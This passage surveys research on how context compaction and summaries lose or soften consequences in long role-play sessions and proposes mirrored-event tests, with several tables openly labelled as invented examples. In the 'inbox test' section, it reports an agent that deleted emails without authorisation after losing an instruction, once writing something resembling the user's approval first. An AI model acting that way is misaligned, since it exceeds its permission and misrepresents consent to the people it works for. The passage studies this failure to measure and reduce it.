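No sentence here is plainly false, but nothing in the narrator's text on turn 158 would stop Edda from holding a rope. The model could not restore the detail in the summary after turn 150, because it wrote that summary from an earlier one that already lacked the words "cannot grip".

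Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, report that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex start each compaction from the previous summary because rereading everything is expensive, even though they often store the whole transcript. With Claude Fable 5, writing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Role-play sessions are much smaller. At the same prices, summarising all 48,000 tokens of Edda's session in 600 tokens would cost about 50 cents, so a game could sometimes afford to go back to the original turns.

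The model also has to write each summary before anyone knows what the player will try next, so nothing on turn 50 indicates that a rope will matter on turn 158.

### Omission, weakening and false resolution

A summary can lose a consequence by leaving it out, by making it milder, or by stating that it has ended when it hasn't.

| Ledger entry | Omission | Weakening | False resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
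| Crushed left hand | No mention of the hand | "Edda's hand is sore" | "Edda's hand has healed" |
| Forty silver owed to Maren | No mention of the loan | "Edda owes Maren a little money" | "Edda has settled up with Maren" |
| Tobin's lost trust | No mention of the lie | "Edda and Tobin had a disagreement" | "Edda and Tobin made up" |

If the summary omits the injury, the narrator will probably write the character with two working hands, since that is the norm. Weakening is harder to detect, because a narrator that follows its summary exactly will treat the injury as mild, and a reader who sees only the transcript could mistake this for softening by the narrator. False resolution does the most damage because it adds a statement to the context that contradicts the consequence.

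### Standing instructions in long histories

The most detailed measurements of omission concern instructions to assistants. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that stay in force until the user withdraws them, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". Their test, ConPact, adds one of 15 such instructions to a history of about 100,000 tokens, normally in the user's first message. The histories are chats joined end to end, sessions of tool-using agents, and long research sessions. GPT-5.4 then judges whether a summary of the history still contains the instruction. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries that both graded.

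On average, 17 per cent of the instructions survived, but this figure combines very different methods. Keeping only the last five turns, or deleting individual words, preserved almost none of them. The open-weight models that summarised the 100,000-token histories kept about 9 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini, summarising 220,000-token histories, kept between 7 and 98 per cent, depending on the prompt and the kind of history.

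The summaries were also short, averaging between about 350 and 860 tokens, and they grew very little when the history was longer. The table shows how length and position affected the best open-weight summariser on the agent sessions.

| Position of the instruction | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% kept | 36% kept |
| Middle | 70% kept | 57% kept |
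| Last user message | 81% kept | 80% kept |

Wang and colleagues think this is because the request for a summary comes right after the history, closest to the latest instructions. Edda's accident on turn 6 is therefore more likely to be lost. Repetition helps, and most of the gain comes from the first ten mentions. A hand injury that the narrator keeps mentioning should survive more often than a debt that nobody mentions, so the tester should record how often each consequence comes up before a compaction.

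### The inbox test

Wang and colleagues also tested what an agent does after it loses an instruction. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted user then wrote something like "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletions. The researchers tried five such phrases on each of 20 compacted sessions, which gave 100 continuations.

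| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations whose summary omitted the instruction (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8 per cent). The difference is large, but it comes from only 20 summaries, five of which kept the instruction.

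In the 13 violations after a restatement, the agent failed to use an instruction it had just received. In one, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. A narrator would fail in much the same way if it had Edda's injury in its context but invented a healer so that she could climb.

### Effective retention

An instruction can survive in a summary without affecting what the model does, and a model may do the right thing without ever having received the instruction. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure effective retention:

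ER = (*c*<sub>summary</sub> − *c*<sub>without</sub>) / (*c*<sub>restated</sub> − *c*<sub>without</sub>)

Here *c* is the share of cases in which the model complies when given only the summary, a full history that never contained the instruction, or a summary with the instruction restated after it. An ER of 0 means that the summary preserved none of the instruction's effect, and an ER of 1 means that the summary worked as well as restating the instruction.

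In the main test the model chose between two responses, one of which complied, so it was right about half the time by luck. For the most successful open-weight summariser on the agent sessions, compliance was 46.1 per cent without the instruction, 60.7 per cent with the summary and 98.4 per cent with the restatement:

ER = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3 ≈ 0.28

Even with the full history, including the instruction from 100,000 tokens earlier, compliance was only 65.1 per cent, or 0.36 on the same scale. Most of the shortfall therefore existed before any compaction.

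A second test used six of the instructions and let the model write its own reply or call a tool. Compliance was 27.8 per cent without the instruction, 73.4 per cent with the full history, 31.8 per cent with the summary and 99.7 per cent with the restatement. On this test the full history scores 0.63 and the summary 0.06, so compaction removed most of the instruction's effect. This result is probably the better guide for role-play, because narration is more like writing a free reply than choosing between two options, but it rests on only six instructions.

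### Keeping a separate list

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store lasting instructions separately from the summary. A small model copies any lasting instruction from each user message into a list, which the software attaches after the summary. The lists contained 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction helped much less, raising retention on the joined chats from 1 to 25 per cent for one model and from 3 to 38 per cent for another.

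Like story consequences, instructions may appear only once, early on, and limit what can happen later even though the next scene can be written without them. But ConPact's inserted instructions were unrelated to the conversations around them, while Edda's accident is part of the plot. A model summarising the story may be more likely to keep the accident, so 17 per cent may be too pessimistic for role-play.

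In other respects, consequences are harder to preserve than instructions. A small model can recognise an instruction from a single user message, but a consequence may first appear in the narrator's reply. Consequences also vary in severity, and they can heal or end. A list for role-play would have to draw on both sides of the conversation and revise its entries, as the structured state did in Wan and Chen's novels.

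### What summaries of real coding sessions drop

Instructions survive much better when they belong to the work in progress. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent and extracted 269 requirements that were still in force when a compaction happened. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. (A judge from another model family put the figure at about 75 per cent.)

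| Kind of requirement | Dropped from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

By analogy, a summary of Edda's session would probably keep her search for the missing church bell, because the story can't continue without it. Her inability to grip is more like a rule about what to leave alone. The summary contradicted only three of the 269 requirements, which suggests that false resolution is much rarer than omission, at least in coding. The judge had no category for requirements that the summary weakened.

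Losses like these may not show up in an agent's test scores. On three long benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the agent can reread its work on disk. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) also found that saved work makes up for part of the loss. Agents that continued from the saved state of their environment, without the earlier conversation, scored 18 to 56 points higher than agents that started over. A free-prose role-play has no such files, so once the summary drops Edda's injury, the narrator cannot look it up.

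The rules of a task can disappear in the same way. In one of the three benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program and is forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or derive its version from the original. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep lasting constraints. The rise may be partly due to a change in the mix of models. The GPT models compacted their context much more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so they supply most of the later summaries, and they also dropped more rules per summary (2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 1.76 for GPT-5.4, against 0.51 for Opus).

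### Three summaries in a row

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, followed the same details through successive summaries. They placed 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in an 88-turn conversation. They had a model summarise the conversation, added more work, and had the model summarise again. The table gives the average of five runs.

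| Summaries so far | Total compression | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

Most of the lost decisions disappeared abruptly. Only 9 per cent were partly correct after the first summary, but 37 per cent were gone after the second, so at least 28 per cent went from fully correct to lost in one step. Edda's injury might likewise vanish between two summaries without first being reduced to "sore". Compression probably explains much of the gap between 91 per cent here and about 9 per cent in ConPact, whose summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the originals.

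When the model lost a decision, it carried on with the default and gave no sign of doubt. But it acknowledged missing information when asked directly. In another experiment, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 invented drug measurements into about 3,000 characters and asked the model about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and said it lacked the information for the other twelve.

The 60 per cent loss is not a reliable estimate. The summary had 3,000 characters, or 1.5 per measurement, so it can't have contained anything close to 40 per cent of the measurements. In the paper's comparison of models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none right after only fivefold compression. The pattern of answers is still useful because it suggests that a recall probe can easily detect an omission. A narrator, however, can't reply that it doesn't know whether Edda has two good hands, and has to write the climb as if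 one or the other were true.

### Stored but never delivered

A memory system can also record a consequence correctly but fail to pass it to the model. *Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for writers of serial fiction. After each chapter, a model records details such as who knows a secret, where an object is, how a relationship has changed and which promises are still open. The researchers tested the system on 176 questions about five 50-chapter serials. Each question required evidence from at least two chapters, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered using what each system supplied.

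| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Records in chapter order, cut off at 12,000 characters | 35.8% |
| Records chosen to suit the question, within the same limit | 89.8% |
| Full text of all earlier chapters | 85.2% |
| Full text of only the chapters containing the answer | 100% |

The first two rows use the same store of records. Its typical size was 228,000 characters, so cutting it at 12,000 left roughly the first three chapters. The model answered 101 questions correctly with chosen records but not with the cut-off ones. For 84 of these, the fact was in the store but beyond the cut. For 15, the model received the fact and still answered incorrectly, and for two, the fact was missing from the store. These numbers describe a version that didn't search its records, so they don't show how often a functioning memory system fails. However, *AI Dungeon* can lose the end of its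 summary in a similar way.

The 89.8 per cent also depends on a good search query, and a player's line such as "I take hold of the rope" is a poor one. A bigger store would not have helped in any of the 84 cases. For each opportunity turn, a tester should record both whether the consequence was in the store and whether it reached the narrator.

### A test with three arms

The closest precedent for testing summaries in role-play is an experiment on agents that operate simulated apps. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, stopped an agent at a decision and changed only its record of recent events. They sampled 24 next actions from each version and measured how far these differed from the agent's choices with the full history. The difference was 0.149 when the recent events were kept word for word after an older summary, 0.233 when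 a new summary covered them, and 0.289 when they were missing. Compared with keeping the events word for word, summarising them increased the difference by 60 per cent as much as leaving them out did.

A role-play version can use turn 78, where Edda rows across the river:

1. In the full-history arm, the narrator receives turns 1 to 77 word for word.
2. In the summary arm, a summary replaces turns 1 to 50, and turns 51 to 77 follow word for word.
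3. The third arm uses the same summary, followed by the ledger entry: "Edda's left hand is crushed. She cannot grip or pull with it."

The player's line is identical in all three, and turns 51 to 77 must not mention the hand. The third arm shows the narrator part of the ledger, so it has to run in a copy of the session. A control summary, from a session in which the wheel crushed an empty crate, shows how often Edda would struggle with the oars anyway. These results are invented:

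| Version | Injury honoured | Effective retention |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no accident | 10% | 0 |
| Summary | 35% | 0.33 |
| Full history | 60% | 0.67 |
| Summary plus ledger entry | 85% | 1 |

Compaction lowers the score by 25 points in this example. Adding the ledger entry raises it by 50, but a perfect summary might add less, because the entry also works as a short, recent reminder. In ConPact, restated instructions also beat the full history by a wide margin. Adding the ledger entry to the full history would separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of restoring lost information. If that version also reaches 85 per cent, losing the injury was the only harm the summary did.

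If the summary arm scores as high as the full-history arm, compaction isn't the problem. If all three arms score low, the narrator fails to use even a plain statement of the injury, so better summaries won't help.

One history can produce many different summaries, so the tester should generate about 20 and sample a few replies from each, treating the summary as the unit of analysis. To measure the effect of repeated summarizing, the tester can compare two versions of turn 158, one using the last of three successive summaries and the other using a single summary of the same length that covers turns 1 to 150.

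### Grading the summary for severity

The tester can also grade the summary before the narrator writes anything. The judge receives the ledger entry and the summary, and rates how severe the injury is in the summary, as 0 (absent), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (severe). The judge also notes whether the summary mentions what Edda can't do and whether it describes the injury as over. The three invented summaries of her hand might receive 3, 2 and 1, and only the one after turn 50 mentions her grip.

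This separates losses that a yes-or-no judge combines. ConPact's judge, for example, gives the same answer for a missing instruction and for one too weak to recover. It also helps show where a loss occurred. If an injury is rated 3 in the ledger but 1 in the summary, and the narrator treats it as a 1, the narrator has followed the text it received.

The instructions for a severity judge could follow those Salle and colleagues gave their judges. For the coding sessions, their judge sees only the summary and the list of requirements, and gives its reasoning before its verdict. They compared a similar judge, used for the three benchmark rules, with a human rater on 110 summaries and found high agreement (a kappa of 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the rule). In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge marked a rule as kept and the human marked it as lost. A severity judge may have the same bias.

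### Do summaries make bad events milder?

No known study measures what summaries and memory systems lose in fiction, and the closest evidence is about news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) compared 13,777 articles with summaries from the AI features of three web browsers.

| Quality | Reduced, where the article had it | Added, where the article did not |
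|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

These measures capture tone, and a calm sentence can still report a severe event. A summary could change "Tobin is furious about the lie" to "Tobin no longer trusts Edda" without losing the consequence. Reducing a serious hand injury to "her hand is sore" would lose most of it. Only 2.5 per cent of the sentences in an average summary contradicted the article.

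Summaries also tone down praise. In the same study, 41 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans and 35 per cent of those favourable to Democrats received more neutral summaries, compared with 23 and 33 per cent of articles hostile to each party. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the most common shift in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. In summaries of news interviews, the shifts were from neutral to negative and from negative to neutral.

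Together these results suggest that summaries weaken strong language in general, which would affect Edda's good fortune as well as her injuries. If a summariser understated bad events more than good ones, the narration would look softened even though the narrator had faithfully followed the text it was given. The tester can check for this by grading summaries of mirrored events on the same scale, for example by comparing how often forty silver becomes "a little money" when Edda owes it and when Maren does.

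## Comparing bad consequences with good ones

A narrator that overlooks bad consequences may be going easy on the player, or it may be failing to use earlier events of any kind. To tell which, the tester can run the same session with good events in place of the bad ones. For example, the player's character, Edda, might owe Maren a debt in one version and be owed one by Maren in the other. If the narrator overlooks both debts equally often, it isn't favouring the player, but if it mostly overlooks the debt Edda owes, it may be.

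### Mirrored events

The tester writes a second script that replaces each bad planted event with a good one, and each good event with a bad one. The events stay at the same turns and keep the same length, and the player's later lines don't change.

| Original event | Mirrored event | Later scene | What should follow the mirrored event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel crushes Edda's left hand | A smith gives her a hooked climbing glove | 38: the rope to the mill loft | The climb is faster or safer than with bare hands |
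| She borrows forty silver from Maren | She lends Maren forty silver | 40: Maren's stall | Maren brings up the money, or lets Edda take goods against it |
| She lies to Tobin about opening his letter | She brings him the letter unopened, after refusing a bribe to read it | 42: she asks for his horse | Tobin lends it without conditions |
| She flees from the gate | She holds the gate until help comes | 44: she offers herself as militia captain | Villagers support her |

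If the narrator forgets events, or recalls them but fails to use them, as happens with neutral facts, scores should fall in both the script with bad events and the script with good ones. If it softens bad events, their score should fall more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard design for simulated agents that retrieves praise and criticism with the same priority when they are equally recent, relevant and important, which is one reason to expect forgetting to affect both scripts equally. The narrator should receive the full history in both scripts, because a summary could make bad events milder, which would look like softening by the narrator.

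The measure has to subtract one rate from the other, which is easy to get wrong. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. Their score is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

This score is weak evidence of optimism because it mainly shows whether a model's estimates for success and failure add up to 100. The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two estimates swap places. A model that always answered 80 for success and 20 for failure would score 0, and one that answered 60 for both would score +20. By this score, 14 models are optimistic, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are pessimistic. GPT-5.4-mini's score of +13.1 comes from average estimates of about 57 for success and 56 for failure.

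### The softening estimate

In an invented example, the tester runs 20 sessions of each script, which gives 240 checks of each kind. Some checks drop out because the model fails the recall probe or the consequence doesn't apply, leaving 184 of each kind.

| | Bad events | Good events |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled and relevant | 184 | 184 |
| Honoured | 92 (50%) | 142 (77%) |
| Not honoured | 92 (50%) | 42 (23%) |

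The softening estimate is the difference between the two rates of honouring:

77% − 50% = 27 percentage points

The narrator failed to use 42 of the good events it could recall. At the same rate, it would have failed to use 42 of the bad ones, but it failed to use 92. The extra 50 failures are due to softening.

If the cases were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 184 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 184) ≈ 0.048

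or about 5 points, and the 95 per cent interval would run from 18 to 37 points. But each session supplies about nine cases, and they resemble one another. With the same invented ρ of 0.5 as before, the design effect is 5.1 and the standard error grows to 11 points. The interval then runs from about 6 to 49, so the data still indicate softening but can't show whether it is slight or severe.

The estimate also depends on what the narrator writes when it has no relevant event to use. If Tobin lends his horse to almost anyone, a narrator that ignores Edda's honesty will still appear to honour it. The control runs show how often this happens. If *h* is the share of checks passed after the event and *c* the share passed in control runs, the recall probe's correction for lucky guesses gives the share in which the event really made the difference:

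*u* = (*h* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose the control runs pass 10 per cent of the checks for bad events.

| Good-event checks passed in control runs | Bad events used | Good events used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 67% | 23 points |
| 54% | 44% | 50% | 6 points |

In the second row, most of the apparent softening comes from a narrator that is generous by default. This is worth reporting, but it is a different problem from dropping established bad consequences more often than good ones. The test works best in scenes where Tobin agrees in about half of the control runs, because the outcomes expected after good and bad events are then about equally likely to occur by chance.

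Counting only recalled cases can also distort the comparison. A model might remember a crushed hand more reliably than a glove, so the 184 cases in each arm might not be equally well remembered. The tester should therefore also report results for all applicable checks, including those where recall failed.

### Unequal mirrors and forgiving genres

No two mirrored events are exactly equal. A lender has good reason to mention a debt and a borrower may prefer not to, so Maren's silence is more believable when she is the borrower. This difference would lower the score for good events and hide some softening. The glove is also a poor match for the crushed hand, because Edda could climb without the glove but can't climb properly with a crushed hand.

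People may also react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites psychological findings that people remember insults longer than compliments. If so, Tobin's distrust should last longer than equally strong gratitude, and a narrator that treated the two alike would already be somewhat lenient.

One remedy is to have several readers rate how much each event should change the later scene, without seeing any narration, and to keep only the pairs whose two events get similar ratings. The tester should also use several pairs of each kind. If the gap appears for debts, trust and reputation alike, a flaw in one pair can't explain it.

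The script's description of a character can also affect the results. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas and had users ask them to agree with opinions. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed more often. Models usually agreed less when playing a persona than as a plain assistant, so role-play doesn't by itself make a model more compliant. Still, if the script calls Tobin gentle and forgiving, an early reconciliation may only show that the model is playing him well. His description should be the same in both arms, and some runs should use a stern Tobin.

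Genre is harder to deal with, because readers of a cosy village tale expect injuries to heal and friends to make up, and a narrator that hurries this along may be writing the genre correctly. In a horror story, the expected gap between bad and good consequences might be reversed. The tester can name the genre in the narrator's instructions and run the script in two genres, such as a cosy tale and a grim war story. Softening in the war story would be much harder to explain as a genre convention.

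Human game masters could provide a better standard. They would write the next reply from the same histories, and a judge would grade their replies alongside the model's. If they also honoured good events 27 points more often than bad ones, the model's gap would reflect ordinary storytelling.

### Three more arms

A gap between bad and good events doesn't show its cause. Three more arms can help narrow it down, and each needs both bad and good events.

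In one arm, another character suffers the harm. The wheel crushes the hand of Joss, the miller's apprentice, and on turn 38 Joss climbs the rope. He should climb for his own reasons, such as to fetch his hat, because if he were fetching something for Edda, his fall would also be a setback for the player.

The narrator in the second arm has instructions to be unsparing. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) contains a pair of contrasting instructions that could be a starting point. One calls for forgiveness and second chances, and the other calls for accountability, "natural consequences" and caution about restoring trust. The accountability instruction would probably make Tobin warier even in control runs where Edda never lied. A better instruction would be: "Give every established consequence its full effect, good or bad. Do not add misfortunes that nothing in the story has caused."

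In the third arm, the player says before the story begins that harsh outcomes are welcome, for example "I like it when things go badly for my character, so don't protect her." The instructions given to the narrator stay the same.

| Arm | If the gap nearly disappears | If the gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on Joss | The narrator spares the player's character in particular | It treats misfortune lightly whoever suffers it |
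| Narrator told to be unsparing | It can give bad events their full effect but doesn't do so by default | The instruction is too weak, or the model has trouble writing setbacks |
| Player welcomes harsh outcomes | The default depends on what the player seems to want | The player's wishes are not the cause, or the narrator doesn't act on them |

The results are more useful together. Suppose the gap is 27 points in the basic comparison, 25 when Joss is hurt, 5 with the unsparing instruction and 24 when the player welcomes harsh outcomes. This narrator would generally tell gentle stories unless its instructions told it not to, even if the player welcomed harsh outcomes. If the gap instead fell to 4 points when Joss was hurt and 6 when the player welcomed harsh outcomes, the narrator would appear to be protecting the player.

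A falling gap can also mislead. A harsh narrator might have Edda fall off the rope in the control runs too, and would then pass the checks for bad events without using the injury. The correction for control runs removes this problem if each arm has its own controls.

Comparing the arms requires far more data than the basic comparison. With twenty sessions of each script and the clustering assumed above, the standard error of a difference between two gaps is about 15 points. The tester would need about 50 sessions of each script in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that the gap has closed completely, and about 200 for the same chance of detecting that it has halved. Using recorded histories, as in the distance experiments, would reduce the cost of running these sessions.

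It also helps to include a narrator that should show little or no softening. Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, made *Wayfarer 12B* in response to players who found models too nice to let them fail or die, and it describes the newer Wayfarer Small 2 as tuned for injury, high stakes and harsh consequences. If Wayfarer Small 2 also appeared to soften bad events by 27 points, the cause would more likely be the script or the judge.

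### What written reasoning can add

Many models write out some reasoning before they reply. Suppose that before the climb on turn 38 the narrator writes, "Her hand is crushed, but a fall would be frustrating here, so she makes it." This is good evidence, obtained without a recall probe, that the injury was available to the model at that moment. It also suggests that the narrator set the injury aside to avoid frustrating the player. The tester can check this explanation by having the player ask for setbacks, since the same narrator should then let Edda fall more often.

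The sentence doesn't establish that concern for the player caused the easy climb, because a model's stated reason may not match what it does. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studies this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. An agent may say it is apologising to repair trust and then make a move that doesn't fit that reason. The study treats this as an observable mismatch between language and behaviour, and draws no conclusion about sincerity. A tester can study a narrator in the same way by counting how often its stated reasons predict its narration.

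Reasoning that never mentions the injured hand is even weaker evidence, because the model may have overlooked the injury or taken it into account without writing anything down. Changing the instructions or the player's stated wishes gives stronger evidence about causes, since the tester controls what changes.

More reasoning doesn't seem to fix leniency either. In Chen and colleagues' test of *Call of Cthulhu* rulings, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering waived 13 per cent of the required dice rolls, compared with 10 per cent for the version that doesn't. Only two of the 22 models were reasoning versions, so the sample is small.

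### Positive tilt in single stories

Nobody seems to have run the mirrored comparison with a role-play narrator. There is more evidence about stories that models write alone, and most of it shows a bias towards good fortune.

The best-known early result comes from Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They collected 819 plot summaries of recent films and had GPT-4 write a new plot from each film's genre, opening situation and altered title. Trained annotators then labelled the shape of 440 plots.

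| Shape of the main character's fortunes | Human plots | GPT-4 plots |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

In more than half of GPT-4's plots, the main character fell into trouble and got out of it. This was also the most common shape among the human plots, but GPT-4 used it more often. It also placed the major setback and the climax too early, and the difference in mood between its plots and the human ones grew in the second half.

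Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings pushes models towards a positive, helpful manner, but they didn't test this. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. They also found that adding information about story shapes and turning points to the prompts made the stories more varied and suspenseful, which is some reason to expect the unsparing instruction to have an effect.

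For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt gave only a length and a nationality, as in "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In most of the stories, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organising a festival. The stories sanitise real conflicts and favour nostalgia and reconciliation over tension.

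These stories show what one small model writes when the prompt doesn't ask for anything to go wrong. A role-play is different because the player may already have broken a promise or run from a battle. Other work finds similar patterns in how characters treat one another. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) maps the relationships between characters and finds them markedly more positive in model-written stories than in human ones. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), simulated group conversations tend towards idealised societies without conflict.

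### Tension that disappears early

A narrator can remove a setback's effect by resolving it at once. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. After each sentence of a story, a model wrote 100 possible endings, and a second model checked how many matched what really happened. The share that didn't match is the story's unpredictability score at that point.

They also measured how much of each peak in unpredictability remains at the lowest point over the next ten positions. If a peak of 0.80 is followed by a low of 0.40, half of it remains.

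| Stories | Average unpredictability | Unpredictability in the last fifth | Share of a peak that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Curated amateur stories | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| Uncurated amateur stories | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

The models' stories raise a question and then resolve it quickly. In Edda's story, Tobin might discover the broken seal, feel hurt for a few sentences and forgive her before the scene ends.

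However, the measure doesn't distinguish good endings from bad ones, so a tragedy everyone can see coming would score low and an unexpected rescue would score high. The models also wrote each story in one go from a short prompt. When Sui and colleagues gave a model a detailed plan of what to withhold and when, the gap between its stories and those in *The New Yorker* shrank by about half. So at least part of the difference comes from how people ask for stories.

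Narrators may also become friendlier over a long session. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) followed conversations between models and found that they drifted from debate towards friendliness, as a negativity score fell from 0.311 to 0.128. If narrators drift in the same way, they could soften Maren's anger more on turn 158 than on turn 40 without forgetting the debt. The tester should therefore calculate the gap separately at each checkpoint.

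### Differences between models and prompts

A finding that one model softens bad consequences as narrator may not hold for another model. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2025 to choose 20 story elements, such as events, settings and character traits, from a list of 200. Each model did this 160 times under each of three instructions. Under the basic instruction, about 31 per cent of the elements found in a pair of GPT-5's selections were in both, compared with 8 per cent for Qwen-Max.

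The choice of model generally made a larger difference than whether the instructions were basic, quality-focused or creativity-focused. But when the researchers told GPT-5 to be a hopeful writer or a cynical one, its selections shifted towards sharply different parts of the list. They were about equally varied and repetitive under both instructions, so measuring variety alone would not have revealed the change.

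Although the models in this experiment only planned stories, the result suggests that the unsparing arm could change a narrator's choices considerably. The wording matters because the cynical instruction asked for stories in which good intentions can always fail or backfire, and a narrator given that instruction might punish Edda for holding the gate.

### Villains and grudges

Debts and betrayals depend on other characters acting against the player, and models have trouble playing people who act selfishly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, introduced Moral RolePlay, a test with 800 characters in four groups of 200. A judge listed each departure from the character's described personality and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score for each character is

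*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the highest one and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Self-serving | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop comes between flawed characters and self-serving ones. That is a bad sign for portraying a moneylender like Maren, who doesn't have to be cruel but must put her forty silver ahead of Edda's comfort.

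The drop is fairly small. The 0.59 gap between paragons and villains amounts to about one more minor inconsistency per character. A difference of four speaking turns would change the score by the same amount, so it also matters whether villains spoke as much as heroes. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression, so a poorly played villain isn't always too kind. For example, Maren might shout at Edda in the market and then sell her the lanterns at the usual price.

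Nobody seems to have tested directly whether characters in a long role-play forgive a betrayal too soon. The closest evidence, from games and disputes, is mixed. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compares simulated disputes with human ones. The models reciprocated cooperation more consistently than people did, but were less willing to reciprocate competitive moves. Claude strongly favoured calming the dispute, but GPT-4 escalated readily.

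*The Memory Curse* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite. In a trust game, agents that could see 80 rounds of history cooperated less than partners that could see only two. The difference was 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. Agents with long histories kept retaliating for old defections, whereas a short history had the effect of forgiveness because it no longer included them.

Tobin's quick forgiveness could therefore come from a short memory, which is another reason to check recall first. However, these agents were playing for points and had not been asked to entertain a player.

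### Tests of narrators sparing the player

The closest direct evidence is about single rulings. In Chen and colleagues' *Call of Cthulhu* test, the models waived about 9 per cent of the required dice rolls. In the test's 768 routine situations that needed no roll, they demanded one in only 0.08 per cent of cases, or less than one case per model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically biased towards leniency.

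Differences between the two kinds of case may explain part of the large asymmetry. The routine actions carried no risk, so the models could easily avoid demanding unnecessary rolls. In three of the four wordings, the player made the action sound easier than it was, and none made it sound harder. With neutral wording, the models still waived 3.6 per cent of the required rolls. A more balanced test would add players who exaggerate the danger and check whether the models then demand unnecessary rolls as often as they now waive necessary ones.

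*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) compares how often an agent succeeds at the strategy game *Diplomacy* in a real game engine and inside a language model that predicts what happens next. When the simulating model didn't know the other players' moves, the agent succeeded more often inside several models, including GPT-6 Sol, than in the engine. When the researchers replayed the agent's orders from these simulated games in the real engine, the orders succeeded far less often than plans made in the engine.

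This looks like bias in the player's favor, but it may only be inaccuracy. The simulating model has to predict what the opponents will do, and an agent that adapts to the model's errors can end up with plans that work only in that simulation. Mirrored events would also help distinguish the two here, because inaccuracy alone should remove lucky breaks about as often as setbacks.

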